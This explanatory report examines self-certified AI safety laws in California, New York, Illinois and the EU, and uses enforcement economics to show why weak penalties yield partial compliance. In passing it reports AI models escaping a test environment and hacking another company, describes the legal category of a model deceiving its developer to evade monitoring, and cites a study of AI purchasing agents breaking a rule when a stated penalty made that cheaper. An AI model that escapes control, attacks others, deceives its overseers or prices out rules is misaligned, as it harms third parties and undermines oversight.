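# Compliance with self-certified AI safety rules when penalties are rarely enforced

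## What is a self-certified AI safety rule, and who checks it?

Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have passed laws meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of these laws leave much of the work to the companies that build the systems. A rule is self-certified when the regulated company itself judges whether it meets the rule and declares the result. A public authority may check the declaration later, or never. By contrast, a drug company must submit evidence to a regulator and wait for approval before selling a medicine. Self-certification is common in other industries, though. For example, the maker of an electric kettle sold in Europe applies the CE safety mark based on its own tests and signed declaration.

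Firms certify different things under different rules. A firm may decide whether a rule applies to it, as employers do under Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software. It may write the standard by which others will later judge it, as in California, which requires its largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and limit the severe risks of their models. It may declare that its product meets requirements somebody else wrote, as providers of most "high-risk" systems will do under the EU AI Act before putting them on the market. Or it may report its own accidents, in which case it initially decides whether an event was serious enough to report. New York State will soon require AI developers to make such reports within 72 hours.

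One law can leave several of these tasks to the firm. Deciding whether the law applies is probably the most important, because a firm that decides it isn't covered won't go on to the others. An outsider who sees no declaration from that firm can't tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation called null compliance.

Compliance with self-certified AI safety rules is often partial. Some firms obey and others do not, or one firm fulfills some of its duties and neglects the rest. A firm may also comply only on paper, for example by publishing a required document without changing its conduct as the rule intended. The extent of partial and paper compliance depends partly on what happens to firms that disobey.

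### From violation to payment

Five things must happen for a firm to pay a fine: the firm breaks a rule, somebody with an interest in enforcement learns of it, an authority establishes that the conduct was unlawful, the authority or a court imposes a penalty, and the state collects the money. Self-certification especially hinders the early stages of enforcement.

Enforcement can fail at the first step, because harmful conduct may not be a violation. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law. A firm that writes its own standard can get the same result less visibly by promising so little that harmful conduct does not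 violate it.

Violations are also hard to detect. When a firm is the main source of information about its own conduct, the state learns of a violation mainly from the firm itself, from an employee who speaks up, or from damage too public to hide. Proving that a risk assessment was inadequate or a public statement was false then takes expertise and access, and the company usually knows far more about the model than the state does.

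A finding does not automatically lead to a sanction either. An attorney general has limited staff and other cases, and may prefer a settlement or a different statute. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, it relied on the law against unfair business practices and a public nuisance claim (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). A firm that loses can also appeal for years, negotiate a smaller penalty or not pay.

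The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting through each step after the violation:

expected penalty = fine × P(detection) × P(finding, once detected) × P(sanction, once found) × P(collection, once sanctioned)

Suppose, as an illustration, that the fine for a violation is $1 million and that the state detects one violation in five, proves half of those it detects, penalises half of those it proves and collects nine-tenths of what it imposes. The expected penalty is $1 million × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or $45,000. The remaining $955,000 is the enforcement gap, the difference between the fine the law allows and what a violator can expect to pay. Because the rates are multiplied, a single rate near zero brings the expected penalty close to zero, however high the others are.

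### California: SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the demanding duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

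The central duty is to write, publish and obey a safety framework. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using models internally. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

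The developer must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but the bill leaves open how strict the approach should be. A California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. But once a large developer has published its framework, breaking it violates state law. This constrains developers, but it also gives them a reason to make vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. A developer may revise its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

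A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report is a short document that includes details such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

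All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
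- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is hurt or anything is destroyed. It requires a judgment that the developer is best placed to make, but the developer has reason to make it in its own favour.

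SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so sincerity alone does not excuse a careless claim. But experts disagree about how to measure danger, so many mistaken reassurances could pass as reasonable.

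The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that members of the public have no private right of action, so they cannot sue over a breach themselves. Employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting dangers, but the special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

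SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. Because of this gap in the drafting, a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that failed to report an incident would break the law without being liable for the civil penalty.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The statute does not give the office power to inspect developers or test models. Outsiders can read the published frameworks and transparency reports, but the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year.

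### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted modified versions of the California model. New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

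| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who writes the safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory third-party audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
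| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who may sue for the main penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

In early December 2026, only the California law is in operation. All three states define a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in practically the same way, so an event too small for California's reporting rule will generally be too small for the other two states' rules.

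The New York and California laws differ on checking mostly in their details. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, which is somewhat stricter than California's requirement. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that can write further rules and ask for more reporting. A developer needs that office's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often than quarterly, whereas in California it only has to tell the state.

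Registration may matter more than you would expect from its modest penalties. From January 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in New York, and the new office will publish a list of those that have filed. A large developer missing from the list will be conspicuous, which makes null compliance harder to sustain. After a hearing, the office can also impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, without waiting for the attorney general to sue. The penalty is trivial for a company of this size (about $365,000 a year), but the process from finding a violation to penalizing it is much shorter.

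Illinois has a similar register and daily penalty. Its larger addition is a yearly compliance audit by a third party that is neither the developer nor the regulator. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and makes failure to commission the audit a violation in its own right. A National Law Review summary confirms that the enacted law includes both provisions. Developers will still write their own frameworks, but from 2028 an outside auditor will also judge whether they have followed them.

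### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much broader than the American laws. Its longest list of duties covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. Legislators themselves wrote the basic requirements for things like data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The company that supplies the system, called the "provider", must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements.

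For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out that assessment itself, through a procedure called internal control, and no outside body takes part. The provider checks its quality-management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. Certain biometric systems may instead need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. AI inside regulated products follows the procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body too.

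Before any of this, the provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk. Article 6 allows this for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. The provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system, and give the reasoning to a national authority on request. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules. A wrong classification therefore stands until an authority checks it, though registration gives authorities a record to work from.

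The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn broad requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into something an engineer can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these technical documents, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their original target of April 2025, and the lack of finished standards was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Biometric providers may use internal control only if they apply harmonised standards or an official substitute; otherwise they must go to a notified body. Other providers of listed systems may certify themselves even without standards, based on their own reading of the Act.

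The high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Once the duties apply, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. National authorities check compliance and impose the fines. Individuals can complain to these authorities, but the Act gives no one a right to sue a provider for damages.

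Developers of general-purpose models, the nearest European counterpart to California's frontier developers, have had duties since August 2025. They too assess their own risks, and they must notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. But the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly and, since August 2026, impose fines, again up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. On paper, it has far stronger powers than any of the three American states.

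### Why legislators chose this design

Supporters of self-certified rules most often point to what developers know. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, argues that frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise. It also says lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Having developers design their own safeguards and publish the evidence is supposed to ease this dilemma, because the state can use what it learns from each disclosure in a later law.

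The other standard reason is the speed of AI development. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure because detailed rules can't keep up. A statute that named particular tests in 2025 might well have been obsolete within a year, but a duty to have a framework and keep it current stays relevant for longer. California's legislature could also build on existing practice. It noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently or in enough detail.

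Both arguments are good reasons to let developers write the standard, but much weaker reasons to let them judge whether they have met it. The expert group that advised California on SB 53 used the tobacco industry as its example of why disclosure matters. Tobacco companies knew more than anyone else about smoking and cancer while they concealed what they knew. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept the need for outside checks in principle. Their formula combines trust in developers with verification by government, and they say California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment. Illinois has gone furthest in separating the writing of the standard from the judging of compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the state's audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification.

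Politics explains a good part of the rest. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It included compulsory audits and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. Its successor, SB 53, was milder from the start, and legislators weakened it further. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they made concessions to opponents by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, narrowing several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The developers' expertise and the pace of the technology did not require a lower penalty.

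## Why does a weak penalty produce partial compliance?

Economists usually explain lawbreaking as a comparison of costs and benefits. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility (roughly, satisfaction) than any other use of the same time and resources. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The state can influence the costs by changing the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment.

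Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution rules, gives the version that economists apply to firms. A firm complies if complying costs no more than the expected penalty for disobeying. With c for the firm's cost of compliance and E for the expected penalty, the condition is:

comply if c ≤ E

E is still the fine multiplied by the chances of detection, sanction and collection. For simplicity, the chance of sanction here is the chance that the authority concludes that there was a violation and decides to punish it.

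Firms do not all have the same c. A developer that already employs a safety team can write up its risk assessments cheaply, while a competitor may have to hire people first. Let G(x) stand for the share of firms whose cost of compliance is x or less. Every firm with a cost up to E complies and the others do not, so:

share of firms complying = G(E)

A firm complies if the expected penalty is at least as high as its cost of complying, and that cost varies between firms. Full compliance therefore requires an expected penalty that at least matches the highest of these costs, and zero compliance requires one below the lowest. In between, some firms obey and others don't, so partial compliance is the normal result.

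If firms' compliance costs are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, an expected penalty of $30,000 brings 30% of them into compliance. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty to $60,000 and compliance to 60%. If every firm's costs lie between $400,000 and $600,000, no firm complies at either level of enforcement. The effect of extra enforcement depends on how many firms have costs close to the expected penalty, which regulators rarely know.

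Compliance can also be a matter of degree. Heyes reports an early estimate by a White House council that 65% of industrial sources of air pollution in the US violated their limits, but only 11% of the time, with excess emissions of about 10% of the standard. Such violations can be missing from official records, because regulators normally list a source as compliant until they prove otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

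When firms can choose how far to violate a rule, their choice depends on how fast the penalty rises with the severity of the violation. This principle is called marginal deterrence, and a cap on penalties weakens it. Under California's SB 53, a developer whose violation already carries the maximum penalty pays no more for a worse one.

### Three duties for one developer

The same comparison explains why a firm might meet some duties and neglect others. Take a large developer under a law like SB 53, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. Suppose the state penalises one in five of the violations it detects and collects half of the penalties it imposes. The developer must publish a safety framework, report a critical safety incident that has just occurred, and keep a promise in its framework to delay a launch until certain safeguards are ready. The figures in the table are illustrative.

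| Duty | Cost of complying | Chance of detection if it disobeys | Expected penalty | Does it comply? | Fine that would make compliance pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework | $50,000 | 0.95 | $95,000 | Yes | About $526,000 |
| Report the incident | $500,000 | 0.3 | $30,000 | No | About $16.7 million |
| Delay the launch | $20 million | 0.1 | $10,000 | No | $2 billion |

The expected penalty for not publishing the framework is $1 million × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5, or $95,000, so the developer saves money by publishing. It then keeps quiet about the incident and launches on time. This is paper compliance, because the developer publicly promised a delay in its framework and did not delay.

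Cheap duties are often easy for outsiders to see, because many of them only require a company to produce a document. Expensive duties affect what a company builds and when it can sell it, and outsiders see much less of that. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how the US could require government approval for frontier models, lists unauthorised deployment, including inside the company itself, as the first of five major challenges. Even a regulator that could approve or reject each model would struggle to see how a developer uses one internally.

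Better detection alone would not persuade the developer to report the incident or delay the launch. If the state learned of every hidden incident, the expected penalty would rise to $100,000, only a fifth of the cost of reporting. Even if the developer were certain to pay the full $1 million, it would still save $19 million by launching on time.

Higher fines improve compliance only if they raise the expected penalty above what the developer gains by breaking the rule. Under the $10 million maximum that California's legislature dropped from SB 53, the three expected penalties would have been $950,000, $300,000 and $100,000, and this developer would have made the same three choices. New York's cut looks more important because the RAISE Act's original $30 million maximum for a repeat violation would put the expected penalty for hiding a second incident at $900,000, enough to make reporting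 worthwhile, compared with $90,000 under the current maximum.

European fines are much larger relative to the cost of compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. A provider facing a €400,000 cost and the Act's €15 million fine for breaching the high-risk duties would comply if it thought its overall chance of paying the full fine was above 2.7%. The paper also points out that high compliance costs and heavy fines together give firms a reason to follow the letter of the Act while getting around as much of it as possible.

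*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for India's data protection law. It assumes that compliance costs 100 million rupees a year and that a violator would lose 2.5 billion rupees to the fine and 1 billion to reputational damage. A company then complies if the combined chance of a breach and a sanction exceeds 2.9%. The study concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. This seems right where the fine is many times the cost of complying, as it is here. For the costly duties in the Californian example, the fine is too small.

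Becker's analysis implies that raising fines is a cheap way to strengthen deterrence. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the state can halve the probability of punishment, double the fine and deter just as many of them, while spending less on police and courts. The rarer, heavier fine would be an even stronger deterrent to offenders who dislike risk. But legislators can only raise fines so far. Heyes notes that severe penalties imposed on a few violators may look capricious, and that no firm can pay more than it owns. A large company can even put its riskiest activities into a subsidiary with few assets. The American frontier AI laws give the state limited means of checking compliance, and their low maximum fines don't make up for it.

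### When will a firm report itself?

Admitting a violation can be expensive for a firm. Suppose the developer in the example has launched its model early and the state doesn't know. Its expected penalty is $10,000 if it stays silent, but $100,000 if it confesses, because confessing makes detection certain.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses the option of charging violators less if they come forward. A firm reports itself if the reduced penalty is no higher than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In this case the state would have to offer a penalty of $10,000 or less, a discount of at least 99% from the maximum. A $10,000 penalty would not weaken deterrence, because the developer already expected to pay only that much. The state would also save the cost of finding violators who confess, and firms that dislike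 risk would be better off with a small certain penalty than a large uncertain one.

But punishment also costs money. Heyes summarises a 1993 model by Malik in which both audits and sanctions are costly and the regulator's measurements are imperfect. With self-reporting, the regulator needs to audit firms less often but has to punish them more often. Whether society gains depends on whether auditing or punishing is more expensive and on how accurate the audits are.

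Self-reporting also depends on a credible threat against firms that stay silent. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, modelled a market with a few competing firms, each of which can spend money to make harm less likely. In their model, the amount a firm spends depends on the audit probability multiplied by the full fine, with or without self-reporting. A regulator that introduces self-reporting may then choose a different audit rate, so compliance can rise or fall depending on how many firms compete and whether large firms cost more to audit. A duty to report therefore does not guarantee better conduct, particularly in an industry as concentrated as frontier AI.

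SB 53 does not reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own violation. It does not penalise a developer merely for having an incident, which makes reporting easier. But a report may contain evidence that the developer broke its own framework, or help the state to sue under a different law. Incident reports are confidential, which should spare an honest developer some embarrassment, but the attorney general may still learn what is in them.

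A duty to report can also discourage firms from looking for problems. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) analyses firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes good results and keeps silent about bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether the firm is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm must publish bad results too, so it has less reason to test.

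For example, suppose a developer earns $12 million from a model with good test results, $9 million from one with bad results and $10 million from one that customers know it hasn't tested. Good and bad results are equally likely. If disclosure is compulsory, a developer that tests earns $10.5 million on average, $0.5 million more than one that doesn't. If disclosure is voluntary, suppose a silent developer earns $9.6 million, because customers suspect it may be hiding bad results. A developer that tests can then disclose good results and earn $12 million, or stay silent about bad ones and earn $9.6 million. It earns $10.8 million on average, $1.2 million more than it would without testing. A test that costs $1 million is therefore worth running under voluntary disclosure but not under compulsory disclosure.

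Polinsky and Shavell conclude that compulsory disclosure is clearly better for information firms already have, but that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall once testing is taken into account. They also note that the problem would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly. In practice, testing rules have gaps. US regulations, for example, require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

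SB 53 has a similar weakness because it doesn't prescribe particular tests. Its deadline for reporting an incident also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer may not discover that a model has deceived it unless it monitors its models closely. Closer monitoring may then require the developer to write more reports. Developers do have other reasons to monitor their models, since a deceptive model is a poor product and a danger to its owner.

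Evidence from environmental law fits the theory fairly well. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they find themselves. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared these self-reported violations with those the agency found through its usual enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern reporting duties than emissions. Firms may have hidden their serious violations or avoided looking for them. But EPA inspectors may also have concentrated on the worst offenders, which would make the self-reported violations look mild by comparison.

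Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, found that lower fines for non-compliance can increase compliance when firms must report on themselves. Their model assumes that the regulator can force a known violator to comply. A lower fine makes violators more willing to admit a violation, and the regulator can then order them to fix it. The argument applies only to a limited extent in California, where the office that receives incident reports has no general power to order a developer to change its conduct.

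### How rivals change the cost of compliance

The $20 million cost of delaying a launch is not a fixed property of the developer. Much of it consists of customers who go elsewhere, so it depends on what competitors do. Suppose that a month's delay costs $4 million if the main rival delays too and $20 million if the rival launches on time. If q is the probability that the rival will wait, the expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is:

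4q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 16q

A developer that is sure its rival will wait expects to lose $4 million by waiting too. If it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that its rival will wait, it expects to lose $16 million. Complying therefore costs a developer more when it thinks its rival is less likely to comply.

With an expected penalty of $10,000, none of this affects the outcome, because the developer launches early whatever its rival does. The rival's choice matters when the expected penalty is between $4 million and $20 million. At an expected penalty of $10 million, which would require a much larger fine, each developer would wait if it thought the other was at least 62.5% likely to wait. Two developers that trusted each other to wait would both do so, and two that didn't would both launch early, so each side's expectation would prove correct. The same law could produce either result,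 which makes it hard to predict compliance from the size of the fine.

Rivalry matters less for duties that don't affect sales, such as publishing a framework, which costs about the same whatever competitors do. Rivals may also help enforce the rules, because a developer that has delayed its own launch has good reason to complain about one that hasn't.

There is less evidence that competition leads AI companies to skimp on safety than the idea's prominence in AI policy would suggest. *Certified Safe* lists "safety skimping due to intense competition" among the industry features that increase the risk of large-scale harm, but it assumes this effect rather than measuring it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) seems to point the other way. It models a provider that sells access to an AI model to other firms, which bear some of the costs when the model is unsafe. These firms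 will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

Competition among a developer's customers can increase demand for safety, even though competition among developers puts those that launch late at a disadvantage. The customers in the model care about safety only to the extent that they bear the losses from a failure. If an AI system helps a stranger carry out a cyberattack on a third party, the firms that pay for access may lose nothing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines also increase safety investment, although they reduce the profits from adopting AI and might slow its adoption.

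### Fines as a cost of doing business

In the basic model, as Heyes describes it, firms treat fines like any other business cost. Many people object to this because a legislature that forbids something usually wants it to stop, not to let companies budget for the fine and carry on.

Becker would have accepted some of these purchases. He asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given that preventing them is also costly. If violators' expected payments covered the harm they caused, they would break the rule only when their gain exceeded that harm. The fines in SB 53 are far below that level. The maximum penalty is a thousandth of the $1 billion damage threshold the law sets for a catastrophic risk, so a developer that treats the fine as a price pays a tiny fraction of what an accident could cost other people.

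McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations use AI in their core business. Interviewees reported that companies often see fines as an acceptable risk and tend to do the minimum that the law requires. Five were concerned that fines were too low or not effective enough, but all five thought that fines and orders to stop an activity were at least somewhat helpful, so they wanted stronger penalties. Some interviewees preferred banning a company from an activity after a breach, because this would do more damage to its profits. An order to withdraw a model would have the same advantage over a capped fine, since the developer loses more when the model is more profitable.

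The interviews are useful but modest evidence. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, mostly in jobs such as data analytics and IT security. Much of what the interviewees described was about data protection and security certificates. The interviews don't show how executives at a frontier developer would weigh a $1 million penalty against a launch date.

Stating a penalty may even encourage some decision-makers to treat it as the price of breaking a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this on 12 AI models acting as purchasing agents. Each model's instructions included an environmental regulation for large purchases, and the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the uncertified ones. Specifying a penalty could turn the legal obligation into a calculation that favoured breaking the rule. Compliance varied by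 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions, and some models treated the regulation as binding however the researchers worded it. These results are weak evidence about company directors, but they matter for companies that let AI agents make purchases.

### What the model assumes

The basic calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a firm can influence it. Heyes describes his own earlier model, in which firms invest in being hard to inspect. More frequent inspections or heavier penalties can push them towards less transparent technology and leave the environment worse off, while more thorough inspections push them towards more transparent technology. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. In its model, the chance that usable evidence comes to light depends on how easy the vendor has made its system to audit and how closely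 the customer monitors it.

This limits what higher fines can achieve. With a fine of $20 million, the developer in the three-duty example would expect to pay $600,000 for hiding an incident, so reporting it for $500,000 would be cheaper. But if keeping fewer records reduced the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected penalty would fall to $200,000. The developer would then prefer to hide the incident if concealment cost less than $300,000.

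Firms can also spend money on lawyers after the state catches them. Heyes discusses a model by Kambhu in which a firm can reduce its fine either by cleaning up or by contesting the penalty. A stricter standard increases the fine and makes lawyers a better investment, so firms already violating the standard may clean up less than before. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU AI Act, gives a large company far more reason to fight than a fine of $1 million, so the state's chances of imposing a fine and collecting it may fall as the maximum rises.

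The calculation also treats the firm as a single, rational decision-maker. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of how to design such rules, states that its guarantees assume rational providers and don't physically prevent anyone from releasing a model. Becker did not require perfect knowledge or fast calculation, but firms need at least a rough idea of the odds of a penalty. In a law's first year, they have almost no record of penalties to estimate those odds from. A cautious company may then comply with a duty that the formula would lead it to ignore, while a company that enjoys risk may do the reverse.

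The person who signs a company's declaration may have different interests from its shareholders. Interviewees told McCormack and colleagues that bonuses often depended on goals such as obtaining a compliance certificate, which gave employees a reason to do the minimum or even lie to get one. Two interviewees also mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve compliance. A firm may therefore comply only on paper, even when real compliance would have been in its interest.

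Finally, the expected penalty includes only the fine, not exposure loss, meaning the customers, staff, investment or political goodwill a firm loses when people learn of a violation. Livernois and McKenna wrote their paper to explain why a surprisingly large share of firms met pollution standards even though the expected penalties were low.

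## Why do many firms comply more than the expected penalty predicts?

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American environmental agencies rarely inspected most polluters and rarely fined the violators they found. In Connecticut, which Heyes gives as a typical example, the state issued notices for 800 known violations in an average year and imposed 21 penalties, which averaged $221. That is less than $6 per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. Yet regulators thought most plants obeyed the rules most of the time. The economist Winston Harrington described this pattern in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), and it later became known as the Harrington paradox.

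### Harrington's two groups

Harrington's explanation is that a firm may have more at stake in an inspection than the fine. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by the result of their last inspection. It rarely inspects the lenient group and fines violators there lightly. It inspects the strict group more often and fines violators more heavily. A firm caught violating the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a chance of moving back.

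A firm in the strict group therefore gains two things by complying: it avoids the fine and it may earn a return to lenient treatment. Let c be the cost of complying for one period, p the chance of inspection in the strict group, F the fine there, and u the chance that a firm that passes an inspection moves back. D is how much more the firm expects to pay from now on if it is in the strict group instead of the lenient one, and β is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. The firm complies if:

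c ≤ pF + β × p × u × D

The first term on the right is the ordinary expected penalty. Economists call the second term's effect leverage because it lets a regulator with small fines induce more compliance than the fines alone would.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) uses numbers that show the effect clearly. Complying costs 200 per period. Firms in the strict group face a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so the expected penalty is 150 and a firm that considered only the fine would cheat. But a firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, where the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is 50. With β at 0.9, a firm that cheats in the lenient group and complies in the strict one expects to pay a total of about 599 if it starts in the lenient group and 877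 if it starts in the strict one, so the difference, D, is about 277. The second term is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 277, or about 112, which brings the total incentive to comply to 262, more than the cost of 200.

In the lenient group, the same firm cheats. Its expected fine is 10 and the risk of being moved to the strict group adds about 50, which together are far less than the 200 that complying would cost. In the long run, the firm moves back and forth between the groups and complies about 31% of the time. Harrington's scheme produces some compliance where the basic model predicts none, but with these numbers most firms are in violation at any given time.

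Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who played for money. With the numbers above, students complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one, so leverage seems to have worked. The researchers then cut the chance of moving back to the lenient group from 90% to 10%, which made complying in the strict group less profitable than violating. The model predicts that compliance there would fall from 100% to zero, but it fell only from 63% to 51%. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with another model, in which people usually pick the more profitable option but make mistakes, especially when the options pay about the same. Where nobody has a financial reason to comply, every mistake raises compliance, so mistakes alone can produce some of the excess compliance in the paradox.

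Some evidence suggests that regulators do sort firms in this way. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, in which regulators inspected mills more often for three to six months after a violation. However, Harrington assumed that all firms have the same compliance costs and that the regulator knows them. Raymond (1999), in a reply also titled *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's result does not necessarily hold without those assumptions.

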